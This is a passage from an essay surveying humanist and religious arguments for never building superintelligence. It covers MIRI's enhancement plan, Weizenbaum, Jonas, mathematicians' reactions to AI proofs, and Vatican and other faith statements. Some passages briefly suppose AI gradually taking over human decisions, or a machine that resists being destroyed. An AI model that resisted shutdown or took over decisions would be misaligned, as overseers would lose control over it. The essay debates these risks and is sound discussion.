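The long wait also makes the plan fragile. If a ban collapsed after fifteen years, the enhanced researchers would still be teenagers and would probably have contributed little. Ordinary alignment researchers would have had fifteen more years to work, which might be enough.

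### Cleverer, but not necessarily wiser

Many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are extremely intelligent, and that hasn't made them stop. MIRI itself once doubted whether greater intelligence would help. In *New Paper*, an October 2013 blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's work, it said that iterated selection might substantially change the odds of getting safe AI first, but that the direction was unclear. A smarter humanity might be wiser, but it might also build powerful AI sooner, because capability research is easier than safety research to divide among many people and so would benefit more from a large number of bright new recruits.

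An effective ban would deal with much of this worry, since the recruits could not legally work on making AI more powerful. That is a good reason to stop AI development before enhancing anyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But the safety of enhancement then also depends on how well the ban holds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the people chosen should be visibly altruistic to begin with, that their intelligence should rise slowly, and that they should work in an institution with good incentives. Even then, they think it reasonable to worry that a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" might seize power. Embryo selection makes these safeguards harder to apply, because no one can see how altruistic an embryo is. The children would also choose their own careers. Some would become doctors, and a few might try to start AI companies.

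Another objection is that if people shouldn't trust an AI because they can't inspect how it thinks, they shouldn't trust an enhanced brain either, since they can't inspect that. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that humans have long experience of one another, and that a slightly cleverer person is still a familiar kind of creature. This is convincing for a gain of 10 IQ points, but less convincing for iterated selection pushed many standard deviations beyond the normal range, where Gwern lists the effects as unclear. The answer is therefore weakest for the methods powerful enough for the plan.

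Enhancement could also add to the advantages of the rich. The leaders of the three professional societies warned that if only a privileged few could enhance their children, humanity might split into separate evolutionary branches. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that most parents would probably use the technology reluctantly, because they felt that others had left them no responsible choice. *New cause area*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum for more money and attention for human enhancement, defends enhancement as morally good. One reader agreed in a reply that it had great potential but thought it would be ethical only if people of every class and country could get it.

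Wide access would make enhancement fairer, but MIRI's purpose doesn't require it. A few thousand enhanced researchers might be enough to solve alignment, so the plan could succeed even if no one else were enhanced. And if governments shared the technology more widely, more people would be able to build a superintelligence in secret.

### The allies it would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares know that many people who want to stop superintelligence will dislike this plan. They offer to "shake hands" with them on shutting down frontier AI and to argue later about whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized". Like the 2025 Statement, the offer postpones the disagreement. The draft treaty doesn't require enhancement, so people who oppose enhancement could support the treaty in good conscience.

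The enhancement plan itself would be much harder for the "never" camp to accept. The schoolteacher who fears for human purpose might object both to treating children as something to improve and to giving those children the job of preparing the way for a superintelligence. Religious opponents of superintelligence often object to altering human embryos too, and some reject IVF altogether because clinics discard unused embryos. As a compromise, the plan would give the "never" camp a ban lasting for decades, but the camp could get that from an ordinary conditional prohibition without having to accept genetic enhancement.

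The plan also undermines a precedent that campaigners often cite, the bans on human cloning, as proof that society can refuse a technology. Germline editing is a related technology, and American law effectively forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Using editing to create more intelligent researchers would require ending that restriction. A religious supporter who had been told that humanity wisely stopped altering embryos, and can therefore stop AI, might reasonably ask why some of their new allies want to start again.

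Public opinion might not favour the proposal. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise have. Yet in 16 of the countries, Undark reports, most people called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A campaign to raise intelligence would ask the public to accept much more than the treatment of disease.

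A different version of the plan might attract some people who say "never". In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, the post's writer argues that genetic enhancement could lead to an almost limitless future that "doesn't require building a (potentially) uncontrollable computer god". On this view, smarter humans would be an alternative to superintelligence, not a way to prepare for it. A humanist who cares mainly that people keep doing their own thinking could accept this if he considered the enhanced people fully human. But he would have to trust them to keep the ban, and they would be better able to build a superintelligence than anyone alive today.

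## Humanist arguments that humans should never build superintelligence

A humanist objection to superintelligence appeals to what makes a human life go well, without relying on God or the risk of extinction. The schoolteacher who fears for human purpose has this kind of objection. Writers have raised such objections to powerful technology since the 1970s, long before anyone campaigned against superintelligence, so most of these writers were objecting to other things, such as computer psychotherapists and genetically engineered children. Some of their arguments apply to superintelligence much better than others.

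### Refusing a machine that works

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they can.

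In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, Joseph Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could in principle become. But he thought its intelligence would always be "alien" in some human affairs, because a computer does not grow up as a person does. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that a machine therapist's patients would learn to regard themselves as objects, and that the whole culture would be left with a poorer idea of what a person is.

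According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. He saw deciding as calculation, which a programmer can automate, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotion and much else that nobody can put into numbers. He wanted people to keep making the important choices.

He would therefore say "never" to some uses of a computer, however well it worked and however many people wanted it. But a superintelligence that only designed batteries would break none of his rules. His argument supports a ban on building one only if we also assume that nobody would limit it to such jobs. That seems likely, since companies and governments would want its help with their hardest choices.

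Weizenbaum had trouble saying which jobs computers should be forbidden to do. One of his tests was whether the mere idea ought to disgust any civilised person, and his example was connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Leon Kass later relied on a similar reaction in his case against human cloning. The education writer Stephen Downes finds disgust a weak basis for an ethical rule. Surgeons now connect computers to human brains so that paralysed people can move a cursor, and few people are disgusted. Weizenbaum's minimal rule for his profession, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do", doesn't help either, because people ought to cure diseases and make discoveries, and a superintelligence would take over those jobs.

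### Effort that nobody needs

The schoolteacher's own argument is about purpose. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Much human effort has a point because somebody needs what it produces.
2. A superintelligence would produce nearly all of it better, so nobody would need it from a person.
3. Much human effort would therefore lose its point.
4. Nothing a superintelligence gave people would make up for that loss.
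5. So humans should never build one.

Evidence of safety doesn't weaken this argument, but the fourth premise is hard to defend. Someone dying of cancer might gladly give up being needed in exchange for a cure.

*Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy published in Wired in April 2000, contains a bleak version of the argument. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes a future in which machines do everything better than people and a kindly elite controls the machines. The elite makes sure that everyone is fed and has "a wholesome hobby", but life is so purposeless that people have to be re-engineered to stop them minding. Joy learned only after turning the page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. He called Kaczynski's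 actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Stop AI makes the complaint in more ordinary terms, warning in its proposal that people who enjoyed their work will lose their purpose in life. It assumes that people in China and Russia don't want to live in a world "where they can't feel useful" either. Its remedy is to let the members of each profession vote to ban AI from a given task.

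The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave the argument a different emphasis in *Enough* (2003), a book mainly about genetic engineering. He describes running a marathon to the limit of his strength, and asks what the race would mean to a runner whose parents had bought her better genes, since she could never be sure that the achievement was her own. This is a good objection to MIRI's plan to enhance children, but it doesn't carry over easily to superintelligence. McKibben was afraid of changing the runner, and a superintelligence could outperform people without changing them, just as a car could have covered his course in under an hour without taking anything away from his race.

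People still do many things that machines do better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still play chess and prefer to watch other people play it. The philosopher John Danaher builds on such cases in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most paid work is bad for the people who do it and would welcome its end. But he admits that automation could also cut the link between what people do and the good that results, in science and charity as well as in jobs. He proposes a life built largely around games, in which players accept unnecessary obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. The skill and friendship in a game are real even if nothing depends on who wins.

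Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that everything has gone well, and points out that people might then lose their reasons even for leisure activities. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. A robot might be better than a parent at looking after a child. Bostrom still thinks that life could be very good. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. Some real purposes would also remain, because other people's wishes can create them. For example, a friend might want you to sing at her wedding even if a machine could sing better.

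This reply is strong for love, games and much of art, but weaker for work that people do for the sake of the result. A doctor who has spent thirty years trying to cure a disease wants the patients to get well. If a machine cured them, she should be delighted for them, but she would still have lost something that an equally difficult puzzle would not replace.

The argument from purpose is therefore too broad as it stands, though some people would lose a great deal. It is a factual question how many people would be affected and how badly. The schoolteacher would still object to a superintelligence that was safe and popular, but if the people whose work had been most thoroughly automated turned out to be thriving, he should reconsider his objection or base it on a different argument.

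### What mathematicians said in 2026

Mathematics offers an early test. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. On 6 October it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were fully solved, at a computing cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

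Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described his own situation in nearly the same words as the schoolteacher's second premise. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that he expects never again to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem. Any he does prove will be for enjoyment or edification, which Danaher would see as a profession becoming a game.

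Three weeks later, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described how his nine-year-old son had taunted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, because a robot had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for her whole career. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz found the proof almost impossible to read without AI help and called part of it "alien craziness". Aaronson guessed that she was feeling every emotion at once. She had always believed the conjecture, which many colleagues doubted, and now knew that she was right. She thought there might still be a more natural proof, and she imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

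Others were simply sad. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams wrote that the ability to solve problems was ceasing to set mathematicians apart, and that this was hard on those who like solving them. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Xena's blog post *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) describes a PhD student stuck on one step of a proof. ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was.

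In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field and calls AI a fantastic tool for him personally "at this stage in my career". The qualification matters because a professor with a reputation has much less to lose than a student who hoped to earn one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that people responded with anger and frustration when Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI startup, told an audience at Berkeley that students might be entering a profession that would soon not exist.

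Many mathematicians answered that theorems had never been the point of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, had already quoted the geometer Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and that theorems are only part of this. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a machine that answers the most pressing questions, explains its results beautifully and asks deeper questions of its own. He argues that even this machine would not by itself give people understanding, so if people value human understanding, he expects human mathematicians to be needed more than ever. Terence Tao, quoted in Dahlgren's *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, compares a raw proof to raw ingredients and predicts that mathematicians will come to count a problem as solved only once somebody has digested the proof.

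One of the better replies to the argument from purpose is that a machine that finds a proof for you can't also understand it for you. Cynics on social media accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts. Xena replies that experts have known for decades that prize-winning work brings understanding along with a new theorem. But a machine might become a far better teacher than any person, and then people would lose even the job of explaining the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer, whose own methods turned up in two of OpenAI's solutions, warned colleagues that retreating to whatever still looks distinctively human would leave them with a shrinking role.

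Henry Wilton, writing on the same page, pointed to a loss that this reply doesn't cover. He wrote that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and that they give the field its structure and long-term goals. Chess players could keep playing chess after 1997, but nobody can now be the first to settle the Unique Games Conjecture.

For the same reason, a mathematician can't escape the loss by refusing to use AI. Members of the new Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and some renounce AI in their research altogether. One member, Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, said that he would "die on that hill". But their restraint doesn't reopen problems that other people have solved with AI. To protect what they value, they would need everyone else to hold back too, and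 would have to give them a reason to.

Aaronson calls mathematicians' demand that nobody "spoil our fun" untenable, because it serves their careers and comes with no argument that holding back would benefit the public. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he concedes that something would be lost if AI did all such work. But he says most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, and suggests that the remaining few, including himself, should perhaps "get over" themselves. This is a fair answer to mathematicians, but it is less convincing for nurses, builders and teachers, a much larger group who also like to be needed.

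These reactions come mostly from people who chose to post them within days or weeks of the news, and they mix the loss of purpose with fear for jobs and anger at OpenAI. They are good evidence that it hurts to see a machine do your life's work, but they are too recent to show whether the hurt lasts, which would have to be checked later, around 2030. They also offer little direct support for "never". Aaronson, for example, wants the companies to pace their progress and work on alignment, not a permanent ban.

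### Decisions nobody can follow

Another humanist argument concerns self-government:

1. A people governs itself only if it can follow the decisions that shape its life well enough to judge and reverse them.
2. A superintelligence would come to make most of those decisions, in ways that no human could follow.
3. A people that built one would therefore stop governing itself.
4. A people should never give up governing itself, even willingly.
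5. So humans should never build one.

The passage that troubled Joy describes how this might happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the whole system is too complicated for humans to run. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion about the superhuman general AI that companies are now trying to build. He writes that it might treat people well, but that the future would belong to it.

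With a superintelligence, there might be no human expert capable of giving a second opinion. This is one answer to the objection that people already defer to institutions they don't understand. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and probably nobody understands every part of a national power grid, yet we still call countries with central banks self-governing. But voters can replace the politicians who appoint the bankers, and they can listen to other economists who think the bankers are wrong.

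The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests how far deference could reasonably go. No human has read it, and a readable version would run past 250,000 pages (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Mathematicians can still rely on it because they understand the statement being proved and the much simpler program that checks each step. The public could defer to a superintelligence in the same way wherever it had such a checker. No checker exists for whether to go to war or how much to spend on the elderly, because people disagree about what a correct answer would be. The case for deference is therefore good for technical questions but poor for political ones. Weizenbaum drew a similar line between calculation and judgment.

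Suppose that the superintelligence is safe and that the public has voted for it. Someone who values self-government only because people should get what they choose would then have no objection. To keep objecting, they would have to rely on the fourth premise and say that a people may not vote away its power to vote. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it.

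Even this doesn't lead to an unconditional "never". Mill's argument applies only to a choice that people can't take back. If they could really dismiss the superintelligence, or if the law kept it out of political decisions, they would still be governing themselves. Such a law would be very hard to keep in force, for the reasons Joy found in Kaczynski, but that is a prediction about institutions and could be wrong.

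### Limits, and the people not yet born

The third argument holds that people should renounce some powers because limits give human life its form:

1. Limits such as ageing, ignorance and having to choose between good things give human life its form.
2. A superintelligence would let people abolish most of these limits.
3. Beings who had abolished them would no longer live human lives, however contented they were.
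4. Each generation must leave human life possible for the next.
5. So humans should renounce superintelligence for good.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best case for the fourth premise in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984). He asked people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the "permanence of genuine human life". His examples were life extension, the control of behaviour and genetic engineering. He suspected that people need a fixed limit on their time to use it well, and that a world without death would have little room for children, who see everything for the first time.

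Jonas also wanted people to give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of bliss. He thought nobody may gamble with humanity's existence or nature to improve life, even if everyone now living agreed. But he was more willing to allow a desperate gamble to avert a supreme evil. Someone who thinks humanity will probably die out without superintelligence could use that concession to argue for building it.

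MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a reply to Joy, starts from the same ignorance about the future but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that thinking human logic can foresee the effects of what people do is arrogant, and so rejects stopping research into intelligent machines. Most research leaves people a chance to correct their mistakes, but Jonas's inference is better for anything they can't undo.

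Of the three arguments, only this one is unconditional. Someone who holds it would object even to a safe and popular superintelligence, because she objects to abolishing the limits, and a safe machine would abolish them more thoroughly. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about a future in which humans merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Someone who holds this argument would reply that people can get used to losing almost anything, and she wouldn't be swayed by evidence that they were happy afterwards.

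The humanist argument for preserving human limits is hard to apply. Anaesthetics, spectacles and contraception all removed limits that earlier generations took to be part of human life, and hardly anyone wants those limits back. In *Enough*, McKibben argues that people in rich countries have reached a point where more power over nature will take away more than it adds. He would keep ordinary medicine, including gene therapy for people who are already ill, but refuse to engineer children. As evidence that societies can stop, he mentions the Amish, who consider each new technology before accepting it, and Japan, whose rulers largely gave up guns in the seventeenth century. These cases show that restraint is possible, but the argument includes no rule for deciding where to stop.

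The argument for preserving human limits can also count against tool AI, which nearly everyone who wants a ban would keep. If narrow medical tools cured ageing, they would remove that limit as surely as a superintelligence could. To be consistent, a defender of limits would have to oppose those tools too, and would lose most of her allies. If she accepts them, ageing can't be one of the limits she is defending, and she needs to say which limits only a superintelligence threatens.

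The most serious objection is that a permanent ban would bind people not yet born. They might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, because their ancestors thought mortality was good for them. Jonas would reply that we owe later generations the ability to be responsible human beings, not whatever they want, since the technologies he feared could shape their wants too. This answer is coherent, but it requires people alive today to decide what a responsible human being is.

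Defenders of a permanent ban have a simpler reply: building a superintelligence would bind future generations even more tightly. A later parliament can repeal a ban, but later generations might be unable to get rid of a superintelligence. I think most people would find this persuasive, though it works only because the ban can be repealed. Anyone who relies on it is defending a ban that each generation may keep or repeal, and can only hope that none of them repeals it.

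### Who actually says "never"

Aguirre calls for people to "close the gates", but he would let them open the gates later. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision, which he calls momentous and irreversible. A chapter on the essay's website, *Engineering the future*, describes choosing not to replace humanity with machines "at least for a while!" He might eventually accept systems that are "more sovereign" and less like tools, and he hopes they would act as wise benefactors. He thinks that if humans ever stop being in charge, it should be by deliberate choice.

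Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. According to an article on the website of IATP, an American farm policy institute, he cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. His main reason was the danger that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves, and that small groups might be able to build them without large facilities or rare materials. Someone who shared only that fear might relent if there were a reliable defence, even though relinquishment sounds permanent.

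The table applies the same test to each text. The older texts don't discuss a ban on superintelligence, so their answers are inferred from their arguments.

| Text | What it would have people refuse | Would safety and public support be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Computers in jobs that need human judgment or care | No for those jobs, but he would not necessarily forbid the machine |
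| Jonas, 1979 | Gambling with humanity's existence or nature | No, if it changed what humans are |
| Joy, 2000 | Research on self-replicating technologies | Perhaps |
| McKibben, 2003 | Engineered children and other technologies that make people obsolete | Probably not |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Autonomous, general AI smarter than humans | Yes, if humanity as a whole decided |
| Stop AI, undated | AI smarter than humans | No, because it thinks nobody can prove safety |

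Secular campaigners in 2025 and 2026 seem seldom to have argued on humanist grounds alone that superintelligence should never be built. Stephen Fry's and Yuval Noah Harari's remarks about the 2025 Statement hint at such an argument but are too brief to show whether either man holds it. Stop AI gives human thought a special place and mourns the loss of useful work, but it argues that the ban must be permanent because safety is impossible to prove. Its humanism is clearer in a demand that has little to do with superintelligence, that governments ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video and destroy any that already exists. Even this demand it justifies mostly by the harm done through fraud, fake pornography and stolen work.

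## Religious grounds for renouncing superintelligence

Most official religious texts on AI ask for human control and moral limits, and the clearest demand to prohibit superintelligence is conditional. Some religious writers go further and reject even a safe and popular superintelligence. Jews, Christians and Muslims teach that God made human beings and gave them a particular place in the world, and these writers argue that a machine cleverer than all humans would intrude on that place.

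### What religious leaders have asked for

The fullest Catholic discussion of the theology is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved in January 2025. It mentions that "some even argue" AI could one day achieve superintelligence, and that others fear it could "eclipse the human person". Later it warns against worshipping superhuman AI. It doesn't ask governments to forbid superintelligence in either passage. It says the risk of extinction deserves serious attention, but treats the misuse of AI by malicious people as more pressing.

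The Vatican's note is much firmer about weapons. It repeats Francis's call to prohibit weapons that pick and strike targets by themselves, and quotes his statement that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The word "ever" makes this prohibition permanent, but it applies to a use of AI. The note also asks for a clear stand against technologies that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". A Catholic could apply that to superintelligence, but would first have to show that the threat is inherent. Stop AI tries to show this, but theology doesn't settle whether the threat is inherent.

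Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis as head of the Catholic Church and its roughly 1.4 billion members, devoted his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers (Vatican, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

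At the presentation of his encyclical, Pope Leo XIV said that AI must be disarmed (OSV News, *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*, 2026). He had heard about weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". Disarming something is different from abolishing it, since a disarmed country still exists. PauseAI, which wants a ban with conditions, welcomed the encyclical. Its *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* highlights the line "Never has humanity had such power over itself". Pope Francis had used the same sentence in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, so it is not a judgement on superintelligence in particular.

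Leo took a similar position in later remarks. In August 2026 he asked Catholic legislators for legal frameworks and independent oversight, Gioino (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026) reports that in Paris a month later he warned against losing our humanity amid a "paradise of machines" and called for education in ethical discernment. On the flight home he told journalists that he took the experts' warnings seriously but was not in "panic mode". He hoped that dialogue and study would keep AI from reaching "a point where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation", and was "relatively optimistic" that they could. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) adds that the Vatican has set up a commission, at first to coordinate its own use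 of AI.

The phrase "remove humanity from the conversation" covers more than extinction. A superintelligence that kept everyone safe and comfortable while making all the decisions would fail Leo's test, but one that people actually directed might pass. Catholics who follow the subject closely seem to want restraint now. In *Experts*, Christian (2026) reported that two Catholic AI experts thought the industry leaders' calls that September for a slowdown were worth heeding.

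American evangelicals have been calmer about AI than their reputation suggests. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' public policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities" but did not fear it, because they believed that nothing people make can defeat God's plan or replace humanity. The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution on AI rejects both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection". Someone certain that God will not let a machine supplant humanity has, if anything, less reason than an atheist to fear extinction. But that confidence does not excuse recklessness, since most Christians also believe God lets people do terrible things to one another.

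In May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump that they wanted the country to develop powerful AI tools quickly, to cure diseases for example, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The last six words do not rule out a machine that somebody has learned to control. Moore used nearly the same phrase when he later called superintelligence "immoral".

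The most explicit demand came from a group connected with the Vatican. Scientists and others convened by the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti released an appeal, *Fraternity in the Age of AI*, at a meeting at the Vatican in September 2025. They wrote that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and "clear and broad public consent". These are almost exactly the two conditions in the 2025 Statement, which appeared about six weeks later. The appeal even uses "until", which the Statement avoids, so anyone who cites the appeal as a religious "never" has misread it. It is also not Church teaching, and many of its signatories are not religious.

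### Made in the image of God

According to the book of Genesis, God made human beings in his own image. Theologians disagree about what this means. Noreen Herzfeld, who works on theology and computer science, sorted their answers into three groups in *In Our Image* (2002). Some locate the image in human reason, some in people's relationships with God and each other, and some in humanity's job of looking after the earth on God's behalf.

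A superintelligence looks most threatening if the image of God lies in reason, since people would no longer be the best reasoners on earth. But *Antiqua et Nova* says that a person's worth does not depend on any skill or achievement, and it includes unborn children and unconscious people, who can't reason. If this is right, the mere existence of a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not reduce human dignity. An employer who valued people only by comparing their output with the machine's would violate that dignity, but could do so with much weaker AI. The doctrine is therefore a poor reason to forbid building superintelligence, though a good one to restrict how people use it.

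The argument is stronger if being made in God's image means looking after the earth. In Genesis, God puts the first man in a garden to "till" and "keep" it. Christians call this stewardship. A steward manages somebody else's property, so he may hire help but may not give the property away. The evangelicals of 2019 therefore said that people should never use technology to usurp the dominion God had entrusted to humanity alone.

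On the stewardship view, it would be wrong for a superintelligence to govern the world, even if it governed well and had won an election. The humanist argument about self-government does not easily explain why it would be wrong for a people to vote to hand over power. On the stewardship view, it would be wrong because the power was never theirs to give. But stewardship permits a superintelligence that people could overrule and dismiss, as a steward can dismiss a gardener, because it requires permanent human control. Anyone who thinks such control is achievable can accept the whole argument and still say "not yet".

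### A soul, a body and a machine

Catholic teaching holds that a human being is a single nature made of body and soul. *Antiqua et Nova* describes intelligence as belonging to the whole person, who learns through illness, friendship and sunsets as well as through calculation. It calls AI "a tool, not a person" and adds in a footnote that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature", producing the right answers without understanding anything.

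The Vatican can accept that superintelligence, defined by how well it performs tasks, is possible, while denying that the machine would be a mind in the human sense. This removes one common religious objection, that engineers who build a superintelligence are claiming God's power to create minds, because according to Vatican teaching they can't create them.

Another footnote describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming". As a prediction about what machines can do, this looks doubtful after the mathematical proofs of 2026, which few people would have called uncreative if a human had found them. It could instead be a claim about what thinking is, which no proof counts against, but then it doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do.

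The Vatican holds that only a person can be morally responsible, so a human being must answer for every decision people make using AI. If a government let a superintelligence decide whom to imprison, nobody would answer for the decision. The doctrine therefore rules out such uses, as well as treating the machine as a person, but it doesn't forbid building a superintelligence.

### Idols and towers

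Idolatry means giving something else the worship that belongs to God. The best-known biblical case is the golden calf, which the Israelites made and bowed down to while Moses was away. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI may prove more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or seems to. It adds that people who turned to AI as a being greater than themselves would really be worshipping humanity, and would become slaves to their own work. The worry has some basis, since in the 2010s Anthony Levandowski, then a Google engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI.

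The religious prohibition is mainly against worship, so it supports a ban on building superintelligence only if people would inevitably treat it as a god. The religious leaders who asked Max Tegmark why they should help atheists build one evidently thought people would. But that is a question about human behaviour, and many people might simply find the machine useful.

In the Bible, Moses made a bronze serpent at God's command, and Israelites who had been bitten by snakes looked at it and lived. Centuries later people were burning incense to it, so King Hezekiah broke it in pieces. Making the serpent was not a sin, but keeping it once people worshipped it would have been. If a superintelligence were like the serpent, people could build it as long as they could still destroy it. This gives believers a religious reason to insist on the word "controllably" in the 2025 Statement, because nobody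 could destroy a machine that resisted.

In the story of Babel, people who share one language set out to build a tower that reaches the heavens and "make a name" for themselves. God confuses their speech, and they scatter. Preachers usually treat the story as a warning against pride, a reading that fits companies racing to be first. But pride depends on motive, so the warning might not apply to a slow international project whose builders wanted to cure diseases.

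The story of Babel is harder to reconcile with the condition of public buy-in. Everyone in the story supports the tower, and their unity makes the project dangerous. A reader who takes this seriously will not think that a large majority makes superintelligence acceptable. But it is unclear from the text whether every ambitious project is like Babel. Christians have built cathedrals, hospitals and space rockets, and most did not expect God to stop them.

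### Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist views

Judaism has stories about artificial people. In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to another rabbi, Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The Talmud records no rebuke of Rava. Later writers called such a creature a golem, and rabbis debated whether one could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer.

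A thirteenth-century text, retold by the historian Gershom Scholem in *On the Kabbalah and Its Symbolism* (1965), is much sterner. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes off one Hebrew letter, changing the words to "God is dead". He explains that once humans can make a man, people will worship the makers and forget God. They unmake him, and Jeremiah concludes that people should study this art only to know the creator's power, and never practise it.

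This medieval story supports a true "never". The creature harms no one and obeys no evil orders, and the story treats the experiment's success as the problem. The text permits research but forbids construction. However, it is only one story, it has no legal force in Judaism, and Rava's example supports the opposite view.

The Quran calls human beings God's deputies on earth, and says that the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused a trust that humanity then accepted. A Muslim could argue from this, much as Christians argue from stewardship, that people may not pass the trust on to a machine. The text closest to an outright prohibition is a saying of Muhammad that God will challenge those who make images to breathe life into them, and punish them when they can't. Jurists have applied this saying to pictures and statues of living things, and it is not obvious that it covers software with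 no body. Many jurists also presume that a new thing is permitted unless a text forbids it, and no single authority can settle the question for all Muslims.

Buddhists don't believe in a creator God whose work a machine could take over. In conversations published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day take a computer as its body. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), judges machines by whether they help to relieve suffering. A Buddhist could oppose superintelligence because it might cause immense suffering, perhaps including its own. That objection would weaken with better evidence that such suffering could be avoided, so it belongs with "not yet".

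Leaders of these faiths have jointly signed a mild statement, the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which asks for AI that is transparent, accountable, impartial and secure. A Vatican academy launched it in 2020. Microsoft and IBM signed at the start, and they probably would not have done so if it had asked them to give up advanced AI. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in 2023, and Buddhists and others followed at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024.

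### Kingsnorth's refusal

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who joined the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021, goes much further. In *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean the combined power of money, technology and the modern state, which he thinks has been uprooting people from nature, tradition and God for centuries. He traces the Machine to the wish to be like gods, which the serpent awakens in Adam and Eve, and he sees AI as the latest and purest form of that wish. He also takes seriously the possibility that the people building AI are summoning something demonic.

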